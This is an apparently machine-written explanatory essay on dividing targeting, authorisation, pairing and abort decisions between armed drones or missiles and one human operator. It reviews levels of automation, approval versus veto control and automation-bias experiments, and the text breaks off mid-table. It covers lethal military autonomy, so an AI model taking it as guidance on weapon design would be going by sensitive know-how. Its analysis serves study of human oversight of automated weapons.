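# Dividing decisions between autonomous weapons and human operators when one person oversees many

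## The decisions in a strike with several weapons, and who can hold them

A military strike can involve several guided weapons or armed drones flying at once towards several targets, with one person overseeing them from a screen. The strike requires decisions about what the targets are, whether to attack them, which weapon goes where and in what order, and whether to call an attack off. Software can make some of these decisions, and large numbers of weapons create pressure to let it. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain report that the US Navy expected one strike might include 128 Tomahawk cruise missiles, of a new model that operators could redirect in flight. They judged that searching through that many missiles by hand would overwhelm a controller.

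An effector is anything that delivers the attack, such as a missile, a guided bomb or an armed drone. An engagement is one use of force, from identifying a target to assessing the result, and it may involve several effectors. Task allocation is the division of an engagement's decisions between the operator and the software.

### Seven decisions in an invented strike

Suppose one operator has six armed drones that can take new orders by radio. There are four targets: two missile launchers on trucks, a fuel store and a radio relay station. The strike and all the numbers given for it below are invented.

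The first decision is what each object is. If a camera shows a truck with a long load, software needs a clear enough image and a stored description of a launcher to label it as one, and some of its matches will be wrong. A person works from the same image but may also know that a nearby depot moves pipes on similar trucks. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a review of US Army research, describes one common split, in which software detects an object and a person judges its significance.

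Nominating an object means proposing it as a target. Even if an object is a real launcher, commanders may want to leave it alone, perhaps because talks are under way. Software can rank objects against a priority list if someone has written the list and keeps it current. Barnes and colleagues see people as better at handling political implications and changing strategic aims, and software as better at technical problems that have a precise algorithm.

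Authorisation is permission to attack. Whoever gives it has to know who is near the target, what harm the attack would do them, what it would gain, and whether the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force) allow it. A program can confirm that the fuel store lies outside a no-strike zone, but it cannot check a condition that nobody entered.

The next decision is pairing, or which weapon goes to which target. Six drones can be divided among four targets, with at least one for each, in 1,560 ways. Cummings and Guerlain separate finding the candidates for a target from choosing the best one. Finding candidates means applying rules, such as whether a missile has enough fuel to reach the target and carries the right warhead. Choosing the best one is less clear-cut, because it can depend on things the operator knows but the program has no data on. For example, an intelligence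 agency may expect another target to appear soon, which is a reason to hold a missile back, or one missile's communications may be getting worse. A superior can also order a particular missile onto a particular target, in which case neither the operator nor the software chooses.

Sequencing sets the order of the attacks, though the term can also cover pairing, since the two often go together. Six attacks made one after another can be ordered in 720 ways. To choose an order, software needs arrival times and a record of which attacks depend on the result of an earlier one, while a person needs to know whether anyone should look at the target between attacks. *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Visser, 2026) sketches a mission in which uncrewed aircraft manage their own small manoeuvres while a human commander keeps authority over lethal effects and the broader sequence. The order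 also sets the operator's workload, because six attacks spread over twelve minutes leave two minutes for each, while six arriving together leave almost no time.

An abort calls off an authorised attack, before or after launch. Deciding whether to abort requires current information, such as who is at the fuel store now, because this may have changed since the attack was authorised.

The last step in an engagement is assessing the result. Software can compare images from before and after and report that the roof has gone. It is harder to tell whether the store is out of use, and whether that is enough depends on what the commander wanted. An operator who wrongly believes the first attack failed may start the process again and send a second drone to a place where rescuers have since arrived.

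An operator who did all this by hand would make 23 decisions: four identifications, four nominations, four authorisations, six pairings, one running order and four assessments. The operator would also have to watch six drones for a reason to abort.

### Ten levels of automation

The usual way to describe how much of a decision software takes is a ten-step scale. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Later writers condensed the original three-page table. The version below follows Cummings and Guerlain's wording and adds a column for what happens if the operator does nothing.

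| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | No action |
| 4 | Recommends one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Action |
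| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Action |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request | Action |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if its program selects that | Action |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Action |

Assigning one level of automation to a whole weapon system makes little sense. In their analysis of the Tomahawk, Cummings and Guerlain put the search for candidate missiles at level 7 or above, because a controller who skips it loses no knowledge needed later. They considered only levels 1 and 2 for weighing those candidates. They generally recommend high levels for rigid tasks with a low chance of failure, and advise against them where outside conditions keep changing, because no decision aid will be perfectly reliable there. Barnes and colleagues similarly distinguish filtering information, which automates well, from choosing an action with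 serious consequences, which usually needs human oversight.

So the invented strike could run at level 4 for identification, level 1 for authorisation, level 7 for listing the drones able to reach each target, level 5 for the running order and level 3 for assessment. Describing it as "a level 5 system" would hide who authorises the attacks, which is what most people would want to know.

Critics of the scale have proposed splitting automation into stages as well as levels: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. That helps, but the scale has another gap that matters more for weapons. It has no level for an action that the computer has already begun and a person can still stop, such as an attack by a drone that is ten minutes from its target.

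### Approval, veto and silence

If the operator says nothing, the attack is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Level 5 is approval control, or "human in the loop", in which no effector attacks until a person approves. Level 6 is veto control, or "human on the loop", in which the attack proceeds unless a person stops it. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) define the two in much the same way in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*. By their definitions, a system with a human in the loop cannot produce an output without that person's decision, while a system with a human on the loop can, though the person supervises it and may alter what it does.

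Suppose the software proposes all six attacks at once and gives the operator 30 seconds to respond. If checking one proposal properly takes ten seconds, the operator can check only three. Under approval control, the other three drones wait, and a launcher may drive away in the meantime, whereas under veto control they attack without anyone having checked the proposals. The software also cannot distinguish a silent operator who agreed from one who was busy with another drone or had lost the connection.

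The argument for veto control is speed. Barnes and colleagues say that it may be impractical for a human to approve each decision when conditions change fast, particularly if that person controls many systems. In their example of missile defence, an operator can override the automation until a critical time limit, after which the defences fire on their own. Waiting is very dangerous when a missile is incoming. The argument is weaker for most planned strikes, because a target such as a fuel store will still be there tomorrow.

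Approval control has its own weakness, which is that people approve requests out of habit. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish between a person the process needs in order to produce any output and a person outside the process who can correct it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses this distinction to conclude that only the correcting role is oversight in the proper sense. Someone who must approve every output fills the first role, and provides no oversight if they approve out of habit.

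This seems right about a bored approver, but it leaves out what happens when the operator does nothing. An operator who approves six attacks without checking them adds no more judgement than one who lets six veto countdowns run out without checking. But if the operator is absent or the link fails, all six attacks go ahead under veto control, while no new attacks start under approval control.

Describing a person as "in" or "on" the loop tends to obscure which decisions that person can make. *Humanwashing* (2026) notes that "on the loop" usually means that a person could intervene but need not, and argues that placing a human in, on or next to a loop communicates little about what control that person has. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means passing on information, whereas an engineer's control loop runs back to where it started. An operator who has six video feeds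 but cannot change what the drones do is in the loop only in the everyday sense.

### One shot, a list, or an area

A person can authorise each shot, a list of targets, or any target of a given kind within a set area and period. The scope of the authorisation is separate from whether silence counts as approval.

| What the person authorises | Human authorisations in the example | What the person has in view | What can follow without another yes |
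|---|---|---|---|
| Each shot | 6 | This drone, this target, this moment | One attack |
| A list of targets | 4, or 1 if the list goes through whole | Four particular targets, but not the moment of each attack | Six attacks on those four targets |
| An area and a period | 1 | A type of target, a boundary and a time limit | Up to six attacks on whatever the software matches |

The drop from six to one is only part of the change. An operator who approves a list has still judged each of the four targets, though perhaps hours earlier, while an operator who approves an area and a period has judged none of them. If another truck that resembles a launcher drives into the area, the software can send a drone to attack it under the same approval.

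People can keep some control over a weapon after authorising it to attack within an area. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that diplomats discussing such weapons at the United Nations have come to recognise three kinds of control: limits on the weapon, such as the types of target; limits on where people use it; and human interaction with it during use. Baum and Laux call setting limits beforehand anticipatory oversight. The person judges whether the permitted range of decisions is tight enough, rather than whether a particular attack is acceptable. They expect this to remain workable where software acts too fast and at too large a scale for people to react. It is weakest when circumstances change in ways nobody foresaw. Puscas therefore treats the operator's interface as the means of stepping in when other forms of control falter or events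 make the plan obsolete.

Some swarm designs leave little choice about how much a human can decide. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich compare swarms that take orders from a central node with swarms whose members coordinate among themselves. They find that it is virtually impossible for humans to participate actively in a self-coordinating swarm's decisions, and that real-time supervision suits such swarms poorly. That leaves periodic review and limits set in advance. Their ratings are qualitative summaries of trends in other studies rather than measurements, so they mainly support a general expectation.

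A single strike can have different defaults for decisions of different scope. If the operator approves the list of four targets and can still stop each drone, the operator has approval control over the list and veto control over each shot. People who disagree about whether such a strike has "a human in the loop" may be referring to different decisions within it.

Official definitions only partly resolve this. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the US definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Yet the Congressional Research Service (2026) equates the same concept of autonomy with "human out of the loop" and contrasts it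 with human-supervised weapons. A drone that searches an area while an operator supervises it is therefore autonomous on the first reading but not on the second.

### The operator as supervisor

Once software flies the drones and proposes the attacks, the operator's work is supervisory control, which means setting goals for automated systems, monitoring them and stepping in when needed. Sheridan and Verplank studied it in undersea vehicles whose onboard computers could act alone for short periods under restricted conditions while a person watched and occasionally took over. By 1983, automation had made such jobs widespread, and the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* described them as giving operators very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

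To step in usefully, the operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. An operator may see a bus on the screen and understand that it carries civilians, but fail to foresee that it will reach the fuel store just before the drone does. Situation awareness takes time to build, and an operator who turns to a drone's video feed without prior context does not yet have it.

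A more reliable system can also leave its supervisor less ready for a failure. The Future of Life Institute cites research in which people stopped paying attention to systems that rarely had problems, such as self-driving cars, and then struggled to refocus when a problem arose.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a well-known case. The ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and the navigation system began estimating its position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours the crew followed the electronic chart while the error in the estimate grew. They did not act on signals from nearby boats, lights on the shore or the changed colour of the water, and the ship ran aground.

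Cummings and Guerlain expected the same bias at levels 5 and 6 of the Tomahawk design. A controller who has skipped the earlier steps has little to check the computer's choice against at the final confirmation, and may accept it whether or not it is correct. Cummings and Guerlain later tested a decision aid for missile retargeting on students. One proposed remedy is to replace high levels of automation with intermediate ones. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved and so preserve their awareness. These levels take more of the operator's time, and an operator with six drones has less time for each.

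### Why abort is different

If the operator is slow to nominate a target or approve a pairing, the strike usually waits. An abort has a deadline, because after launch the attack proceeds unless somebody stops it. Every strike is therefore under veto control from then on, even if a person approved each shot.

Suppose a bus stops beside the fuel store 60 seconds before a drone arrives, and the drone can no longer turn away in its last 15 seconds. The abort succeeds only if

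picture delay + time to notice + time to judge + time to send the order ≤ 45 seconds.

If the picture takes two seconds to arrive, judging it takes ten and sending the decision takes one, the operator has 32 seconds left to notice the bus. If all six drones are in the air and the operator watches each video feed for ten seconds in turn, each feed goes unwatched for 50 seconds in every minute. The operator returns too late if the bus appears in the first 18 of those 50 seconds, which is 30 per cent of each minute. With five drones the figure is 16 per cent. With four it is zero, because the operator is never away from a feed for more than 30 seconds.

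This calculation is optimistic because it assumes an operator who never tires, never lingers on one feed and recognises the bus at first glance. Even so, going from four drones to six turns a dependable safeguard into one that fails almost a third of the time, without any mistake by the operator. Estimates of fan-out, the number of weapons one person can manage to an acceptable standard, therefore depend a good deal on whether the task includes aborts.

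The order to abort also has to reach the weapon. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons required semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned craft to be designed so that, if communications were lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. That rule does not by itself stop the attack on the fuel store, because the operator selected that target before the bus came. In one of Visser's scenarios, the aircrew keep full authority to proceed, abort or re-task until they release their missiles. They then fly away with no further contact, so they cannot abort the attack however long the missiles keep flying.

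Software can hold part of the abort decision. Even without a link, a drone can follow an instruction to turn away if the target no longer matches its description or has moved outside a boundary. A false alarm then means a missed target, which is usually the less serious mistake. But somebody has to write each condition in advance, and a program that checks only whether the target is still a fuel store will not react to a bus pulling up beside it. The law of armed conflict can require calling off an attack, and when the reason is a change that nobody wrote a condition for, that duty rests on a person, who has to notice the change in time.

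## Experiments on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight

Older Tomahawk cruise missiles flew to a planned target that nobody could change after launch. In the early 2000s, the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, which could be redirected in flight. The Navy also wanted some missiles to circle until a target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher whose position is unknown until it starts transmitting. According to *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, a paper on designing software for jobs that do not exist yet, the upgrade required an entire system of human control where there had been none.

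Designers of a decision aid normally watch experienced operators and ask them how they decide. This missile had no operators to watch, and the Navy foresaw strikes of up to 128 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain therefore began by asking what a human or computer would need to find out before redirecting a missile.

### The decision ladder

They used the decision ladder, a diagram Rasmussen introduced in 1976 to describe control tasks. One side lists the steps for working out what is happening, the judgement is at the top, and the other side lists the steps for carrying it out. Between steps, the diagram shows what the decision-maker knows at that point. It doesn't specify who takes each step.

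When a new target appears, a person or a program checks which Tomahawks are already committed to which targets and picks out those that could reach the new one. The person or program then repeatedly compares the candidates and predicts what would happen if each one left its old target, until one choice looks best. The controller then settles on a missile, works out the commands and sends them.

An experienced controller may recognise a familiar situation and skip rungs, going straight to an answer. Controllers also skip the rungs that software handles for them. For each rung that software might take over, Cummings and Guerlain asked what the controller would not know as a result, and whether the controller would need that knowledge later.

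Because of that question, they put the search for candidates at level 7 or above on the ten-level scale and considered only the two lowest levels for the choice. They had doubts even about displaying the three best missiles. The algorithm that ranks the missiles compares them as a person would, but only with the data it has, so a warning that reaches only the controller cannot change the ranking.

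This is a good argument for showing the controller more than the option the computer ranks highest, but it doesn't settle how much to automate. People also overlook things, especially when they compare many missiles under time pressure. If the information the computer lacks changes the best choice one time in a hundred, a controller who always follows the computer could still do better than one who works unaided. An experiment is needed to find out whether people notice when the computer is missing something.

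### A test on paper

Before building a working simulator, Cummings and Guerlain tested the choosing step on paper. Seventy undergraduates from a University of Virginia class on human–machine interfaces trained for about an hour and a half, and the 64 who passed a quiz on the symbols took part.

Each student received a printed grid with a row for every missile and a column for every target. If a missile could reach the new target, its cell showed the time left to decide. A projector displayed a map of the missiles and targets, and the students heard a briefing on the situation. They then circled the missile they would send while a classmate timed them with a stopwatch.

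Every student did this twice, once with the plain grid and once with a grid on which icons ranked the three possible missiles, from a white circle for a poor fit to a black one for the best. An algorithm computed the ranking from the priorities of the missiles and targets and the time available. Half of the students also received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

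| Comparison | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time, with and without recommendations | Faster with them | < .001 |
| Accuracy, with and without recommendations | No significant difference | .222 |
| Accuracy, right and wrong recommendations | Lower when the recommendation was wrong | .024 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result below .05 significant. The time saving is the best supported of the three results. It is also troubling, because the students took about as long when the advice was wrong as when it was right. If they had noticed that the intelligence clashed with the icons and stopped to think, they would probably have taken longer when the advice was wrong.

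The p-value of .024 for accuracy comes from comparing students who had right advice with students who had wrong advice. It does not show that the recommendation left people worse off, which would require comparing wrong advice with no advice on the same problem. The problem given with wrong advice also included extra intelligence to consider, so it may simply have been harder. The p-values were calculated with McNemar's test, which is meant for pairs of answers from the same people, but the right and wrong advice seems to have gone to different halves of the class. Cummings and Guerlain accept that the results do not establish cause and effect, and say only that they suggest a bias.

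Better evidence comes from a 2001 experiment, cited by Cummings and Guerlain, in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots computer advice on dealing with ice in flight. Compared with pilots who got no advice, those who got accurate advice did better and those who got wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display information without recommending an action.

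Using students for the missile test was fairly reasonable, since no trained controllers existed. A paper grid can show whether people can read the layout and whether icons sway their answers, but not how they behave while missiles are moving, messages are arriving and a mistake would have consequences. Two trials are also too few for habits to form. A controller who has seen the computer give correct advice two hundred times has good reason to stop checking it, unlike a student who sees its advice once. On the other hand, a trained controller would know more that might contradict the computer. The test is therefore weak evidence of how strong the bias would be in service.

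For the working simulator, Cummings and Guerlain chose level 7 for listing the candidates and level 1 for choosing among them. The screen would show every missile able to reach the new target and recommend none. Leaving out recommendations was a sensible default for a weapon, though it gave up the time the students had saved. They planned to reconsider whether to add them after seeing how people used the simulator.

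### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the simulator's two screens. The right screen showed a map and a timeline of each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The left screen showed the grid and a chat window, which carried orders and questions from superiors and status reports from the missiles. Forty-two US Navy personnel took part, and the main results appeared in 2007.

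Participants managed 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that new targets arrived every four minutes in the slower runs and every two minutes in the faster ones. There were 13 or 14 people for each number of missiles, so each person apparently worked with only one number, but at both speeds.

The researchers scored the speed and accuracy of each person's decisions and recorded utilisation, the share of time the person was busy. They also sent questions through the chat window, such as how many targets were short of missiles or which missile could reach a given target soonest. They used reply times to gauge how much attention each person had to spare, and counted correct replies towards a measure of situation awareness.

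Cummings and colleagues found that people controlling 16 missiles performed significantly worse on three objective measures, and that the time they spent on tasks reached saturation. The pattern was the same at both speeds. A review of studies on controlling several drones, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007), treats this as evidence that one operator can control up to 12 missiles.

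Nobody had 13, 14 or 15 missiles, so the drop could begin anywhere between 12 and 16, and the groups were so small that a modest decline at 12 could easily have gone undetected. The result applies only to missiles that fly and navigate by themselves and leave the high-level choices to the operator. Taken at face value, it means that a strike of 128 missiles would need 11 operators if all the missiles were in the air and open to redirection at once.

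Cummings and colleagues found some support in air traffic control, where they say performance also declines significantly beyond 16 aircraft. One such comparison was between controllers handling 17 aircraft and controllers handling 10 or 11, which would fit a limit anywhere in that range. Cummings and colleagues describe their own results as somewhat narrow in scope.

In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) assigned 42 University of Virginia students 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, with or without the decision matrix. The matrix proved useful, but the results did not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. Students may differ from Navy personnel, and failing to confirm an estimate does not prove it wrong. Still, 12 missiles looks like a rough figure for one simulator and one group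 of users, and it would be unwise to base control-room staffing on it.

The evidence on situation awareness is weaker than the evidence on performance. Cummings and colleagues reported that awareness was significantly worse with 16 missiles, but Cummings, writing about the simulator in 2004, reported no significant difference between workload levels. The two findings may come from different comparisons. Cummings suspected that the questions were not sensitive enough, or that the chat window used to measure awareness had disturbed it.

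The participants had repeated instructions to put redirecting missiles first and answering questions last, yet many answered every question before turning to an urgent target. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after a redirection task came up. Chatty people had lower overall scores, with a correlation of −0.29, so chattiness accounted for between 8 and 9 per cent of the variation in scores. Cummings calls this analysis exploratory. It still bears on the missile limit, because some of the messages came from the missiles. More missiles presumably meant more messages, so part of the decline at 16 missiles may be due to the chat window.

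The participants also had a narrower job than a controller would have in a real strike. They handled each new target according to superiors' orders and rules of engagement set beforehand. They mainly decided which missile to send, and the experiments did not measure whether they noticed reasons to abort.

### The 70 per cent threshold

The number of missiles one operator can handle does not apply well to other jobs, because a missile that needs attention every minute is more work than one that needs it every hour. The 2007 study therefore also proposed a limit on utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy. Performance got significantly worse when utilisation exceeded 70 per cent. If a new target arrives every two minutes, that limit allows 84 seconds of work in each interval.

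Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011), in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, trace the 70 per cent figure to simulations that Schmidt published in 1978, in which the average delay before a controller dealt with a task rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65 to 75 per cent. They add that Cummings and others found the same effect in 2010 among operators who used planning algorithms to control several drones.

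Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why delay grows faster than workload. In its simplest model, tasks arrive at random and vary randomly in length, and

average wait = average task length × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is utilisation. At 50 per cent, a new task waits on average for as long as one task takes. At 90 per cent it waits nine times as long. The curve is smooth, with nothing special about 70 per cent. But a missile can reach a new target only if the decision comes in time, so a long enough wait loses the option altogether. A gradual rise in waiting could therefore produce a fairly sudden fall in performance.

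Lee and colleagues looked for the effect of utilisation on errors. Twenty-eight students without air traffic experience set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. They worked in stretches of between 75 seconds and four minutes, with breaks of 7.5 to 30 seconds. Each pattern of work and rest averaged 90 per cent utilisation, but the running figure started as low as 33 per cent after a long break and climbed from there. The chance of an error rose with it in a straight line:

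chance of error = 0.235 + 0.136 × u.

The table sets this line beside the waiting times from the queueing formula.

| Utilisation | Average wait, in task lengths | Chance of error, from the line fitted by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 30% |
| 65% | 1.9 | 32% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 33% |
| 75% | 3.0 | 34% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 36% |

Neither column changes abruptly at 70 per cent. This doesn't refute the Tomahawk result, because all the students averaged 90 per cent over a session and nobody worked below the threshold for long. The running figure also rose with the time since the last break, so fatigue could explain part of the slope.

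The experiment does help with another problem, which is that an average doesn't show how work and rest are spread over time. An operator who is busy for 70 per cent of a 20-minute period could work for 14 minutes and rest for six, or work for seven and rest for three, twice. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between the patterns of work and rest they tested, and no sign that errors built up over a session. But their longest stretch of work was four minutes, and a strike could last much longer.

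Low utilisation may bore operators, but it did not necessarily make them perform worse in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles* (Hart, 2010). Participants searched for, tracked and destroyed targets in a long, slow simulated mission, using several vehicles and an automated planner. They spent most of their time distracted, and their attention declined over the hours. Those who kept more of their attention on the mission tended to do better.

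Hart's participants also did much more than the mission required, and their utilisation drifted towards a similar level whatever those requirements were. Higher utilisation went with better results in searching for and destroying targets, but it interfered with the automation's tracking. This makes 70 per cent harder to use as a planning rule, because a designer who adds up the required tasks will underestimate how busy people are, and some of the extra activity will be useful.

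An average above 70 per cent is a good reason to expect delays, but an average below it does not show that the operator is coping, especially with aborts. If watching the missiles doesn't count as being busy and a new target arrives every two minutes, an operator who is busy exactly 70 per cent of the time has 36 seconds in each interval to look at everything else, or three seconds for each of 12 missiles.

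### Advice that is usually right

An operator who gets no recommendation can't accept a bad one, but has to do all the work of choosing. Cummings and colleagues describe military personnel's reactions to two displays for matching missiles to missions. One gave detailed data with a little filtering. The other showed the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the options. The users generally agreed that the first required too much work, but felt that the second gave too little detail to understand the problem fully.

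A 2006 experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, which Cummings, Bruni and colleagues include in their review, came closer to the conditions in which people stop checking the software's proposals. Operators supervised four, six or eight unmanned combat aircraft whose software proposed plans, including which targets to attack. They could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. Because the proposals were usually correct, the operators came to accept them automatically, and under higher levels of automation they destroyed more objects that were not valid targets.

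These mistakes happened under approval control, so requiring a person's approval did not prevent them. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues consider automation bias more likely still under veto control, and they see it in the friendly-fire shootdowns by the Patriot air-defence system in Iraq. The Dunlap result suggests that an aid that is wrong less often gives the operator fewer bad recommendations to catch, but also less practice at catching them.

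All this evidence on automation bias dates from 2007 or earlier, and the recommendations in the paper test came from a fixed formula, so it is a weak basis for predicting how often people accept bad advice from present-day aids. One difficulty does not depend on the age of the software. A common proposal is for an aid to show its reasons so that the operator can check them. In the paper test, this would have helped only a little, because the reasons would have been sound given the information the computer had. The fact that made the recommendation wrong was in the intelligence given to the students but not in the computer.

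## Experiments with four armed aircraft per operator

A simulation built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Boeing-sponsored research covered more of an operator's job than the Tomahawk experiments had. One person supervised four armed aircraft, fired their weapons in most versions of the test, and sometimes received an order to spare a target that was still in the plan. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) used the simulation to study how much of this work software should take over.

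### Nineteen targets in thirty minutes

The aircraft were identical, flew themselves along planned routes, and took off with a complete plan for destroying a set of air defences. Each 30-minute session had 19 targets. For each target, the operator had a ten-second window to arm the weapon, then 20 seconds to fire it. The plan brought every aircraft to its target 30 seconds early, so an operator who acted on time would have missed no targets as long as the plan held.

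The plan changed often during a session. New targets and threat areas appeared, superiors added or dropped inspections of the damage, and a fault could force an aircraft to return to base. The easier session had seven such changes, about three minutes apart. The harder one had 13, sometimes with two or three in a minute. When superiors withdrew a target, the operator got a red text message and a sound. Operators could also ask to attack a target later than planned. The simulated superiors almost always approved requests made 15 minutes ahead, but never approved those made at the last moment.

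Twelve people took part, ten men and two women, with an average age of 26. Nine were reserve officer trainees or serving officers and nine had piloting experience, but none had operated drones in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did both sessions with one of four displays, so each display had only three users.

| Display, and level of automation | What the software did | Who armed and fired | Results in the harder session |
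|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (1) | Listed times and the next expected action in a text table | Operator | Middling score, most wrong targets |
| Passive (2) | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline | Operator | Middling score, fewer wrong targets |
| Active (4) | Also highlighted busy periods and suggested delays | Operator | Lowest score, longest waits, fewer wrong targets |
| Super active (6) | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds | Software | Highest score, shortest waits, more wrong targets than passive or active |

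The researchers left out level 5, approval control, because they considered it similar to level 6, veto control. That is an odd judgement for a weapon, because if the operator doesn't respond, the weapon holds fire at level 5 but fires at level 6. The experiment compares only firing by hand and firing under veto control, so we can't learn from it how approval control would have performed.

### How more help led to worse scores

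In the easier session, scores did not differ significantly between displays. In the harder session, people whose software gave them advice did worst, although several earlier studies had found that this kind of cooperation between person and computer worked best. Their scores were significantly lower than those of people using the super active display (p = .032).

The active display predicted when several aircraft would need the operator at once, highlighted those periods on the timeline, and suggested delaying the attack on one target. Each suggested delay would remove one clash but could create another, because it usually made the aircraft late for its next target. Operators kept trying to clear every clash. In the harder session, they asked for an average of 27 delays for 19 targets. While they worked on the timeline, they neglected the map, and some flew aircraft straight through threat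 areas shown on it.

The warnings about the next five minutes were usually right, but those about 10 or 15 minutes ahead were much less reliable. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that operators took this into account when they had time, but treated all the warnings as equally likely to be right when under pressure. The display did not show how certain each forecast was.

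People with the plain text table could not easily see future clashes, so they asked for a delay only when they were about to miss a deadline. They also had to compare the times in the table with the mission clock on the other screen, which gave them the better habit of looking at both screens.

These results do not show that forecasts or advice are a bad idea in general. Mitchell and colleagues think the results for their active display are the most likely to be specific to its design, which set no limit on how many busy periods it could highlight. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee describe mixed results from two later experiments on improving scheduling help. *Decision support visualizations for schedule management of multiple unmanned aerial vehicles* compared two displays, StarVis and BarVis, with no display. Both showed the problems in the current schedule and what would happen if the operator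 asked for a change. StarVis gave the best performance and the lowest reported workload, while BarVis gave lower but steadier performance. Displays with the same purpose can evidently lead to different results, so a designer has to test the particular display.

Only three people used each display, so one person's bad day would affect a third of a group's results. Over both sessions, the display's effect on the score was not statistically significant (p = .076), but the effect of the number of changes was (p = .001). People did reliably worse on busier missions, and the display may have made a difference when they were busy.

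### The best score and the wrong targets

The super active display had the highest overall score, which seems to support veto control, but operators also let aircraft destroy targets that superiors had withdrawn. This happened once in the easier session and seven times in the harder one. In the harder session, each of the 12 operators nominally had three chances to make this mistake, so the error rate was about one in five (7 of 36). The true rate is uncertain because operators whose aircraft never reached a withdrawn target had no chance to hit it.

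Users of the manual and super active displays made more of these errors than the others. But there were few errors overall, and the difference between displays was far from significant (p = .878), so these results are a poor basis for ranking the displays by safety. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that manual users were overloaded or had fallen into a fixed routine of scanning the screens. Super active users had less to do, and seem to have left arming and firing to the software without checking it against the latest orders. Cummings and Mitchell suggest this was automation bias, and conclude that veto control may be unsuitable where a wrong automatic action could have severe consequences, such as when releasing a weapon.

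The score did not reflect the seriousness of destroying a withdrawn target, which the operator had been ordered to spare. The penalty was 45 points, the value of an average target, so this error counted about as heavily as missing an ordinary target. A commander would presumably weight the two very differently, and a heavier penalty could have changed which display ranked first.

The super active users correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of those. In the other eight they deleted the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that people understood the situation and were not just clicking on boxes. Timing could also explain it, since the box appeared only in the last 30 seconds and an operator could delete a target earlier. Either way, most of the correct cancellations did not depend on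 the countdown, which is intended as the human safeguard under veto control.

Other experiments have not settled whether approval or veto control gives better performance. Ruff and colleagues found in 2002 that approval control worked best for people supervising up to four aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell report that this advantage disappeared in a later study.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of dividing the work of a simulated surveillance mission between one person and several drones: manual control, advice, approval and veto. Its design was stronger for this comparison because each participant tried all four, so differences between the arrangements could not come from differences between groups of people. The team, which included a researcher from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, expected more autonomous drones to reduce the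 operator's workload, but was less sure about the effect on the mission.

The analysis covered 41 people and excluded six whose measures of trust or distrust were far from the average. This makes the averages less affected by extreme values, but people who trust the software far too much are the ones to worry about under veto control. More than half of the participants had no experience with drones. Because the task was surveillance, it could test whether people identify objects correctly, but not whether they stop a weapon in time.

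### What the aircraft were waiting for

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) used the same experiment to estimate how many aircraft one person could have supervised. Its main addition to earlier work was to include the time an aircraft spends performing below an acceptable standard because a person has not yet corrected the problem.

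An aircraft can wait while the operator works out what the problem is, chooses a solution and sends the order, which is called interaction waiting. It can also wait in a queue while the operator finishes with another aircraft. Or it can wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong, for example when it is circling a target and nobody is giving the order to fire.

| Source of waiting | Average per session | Correlation with the score |
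|---|---|---|
| Operator is dealing with this aircraft | 82 seconds | −0.26 |
| Operator is busy with another aircraft | 35 seconds | −0.59 |
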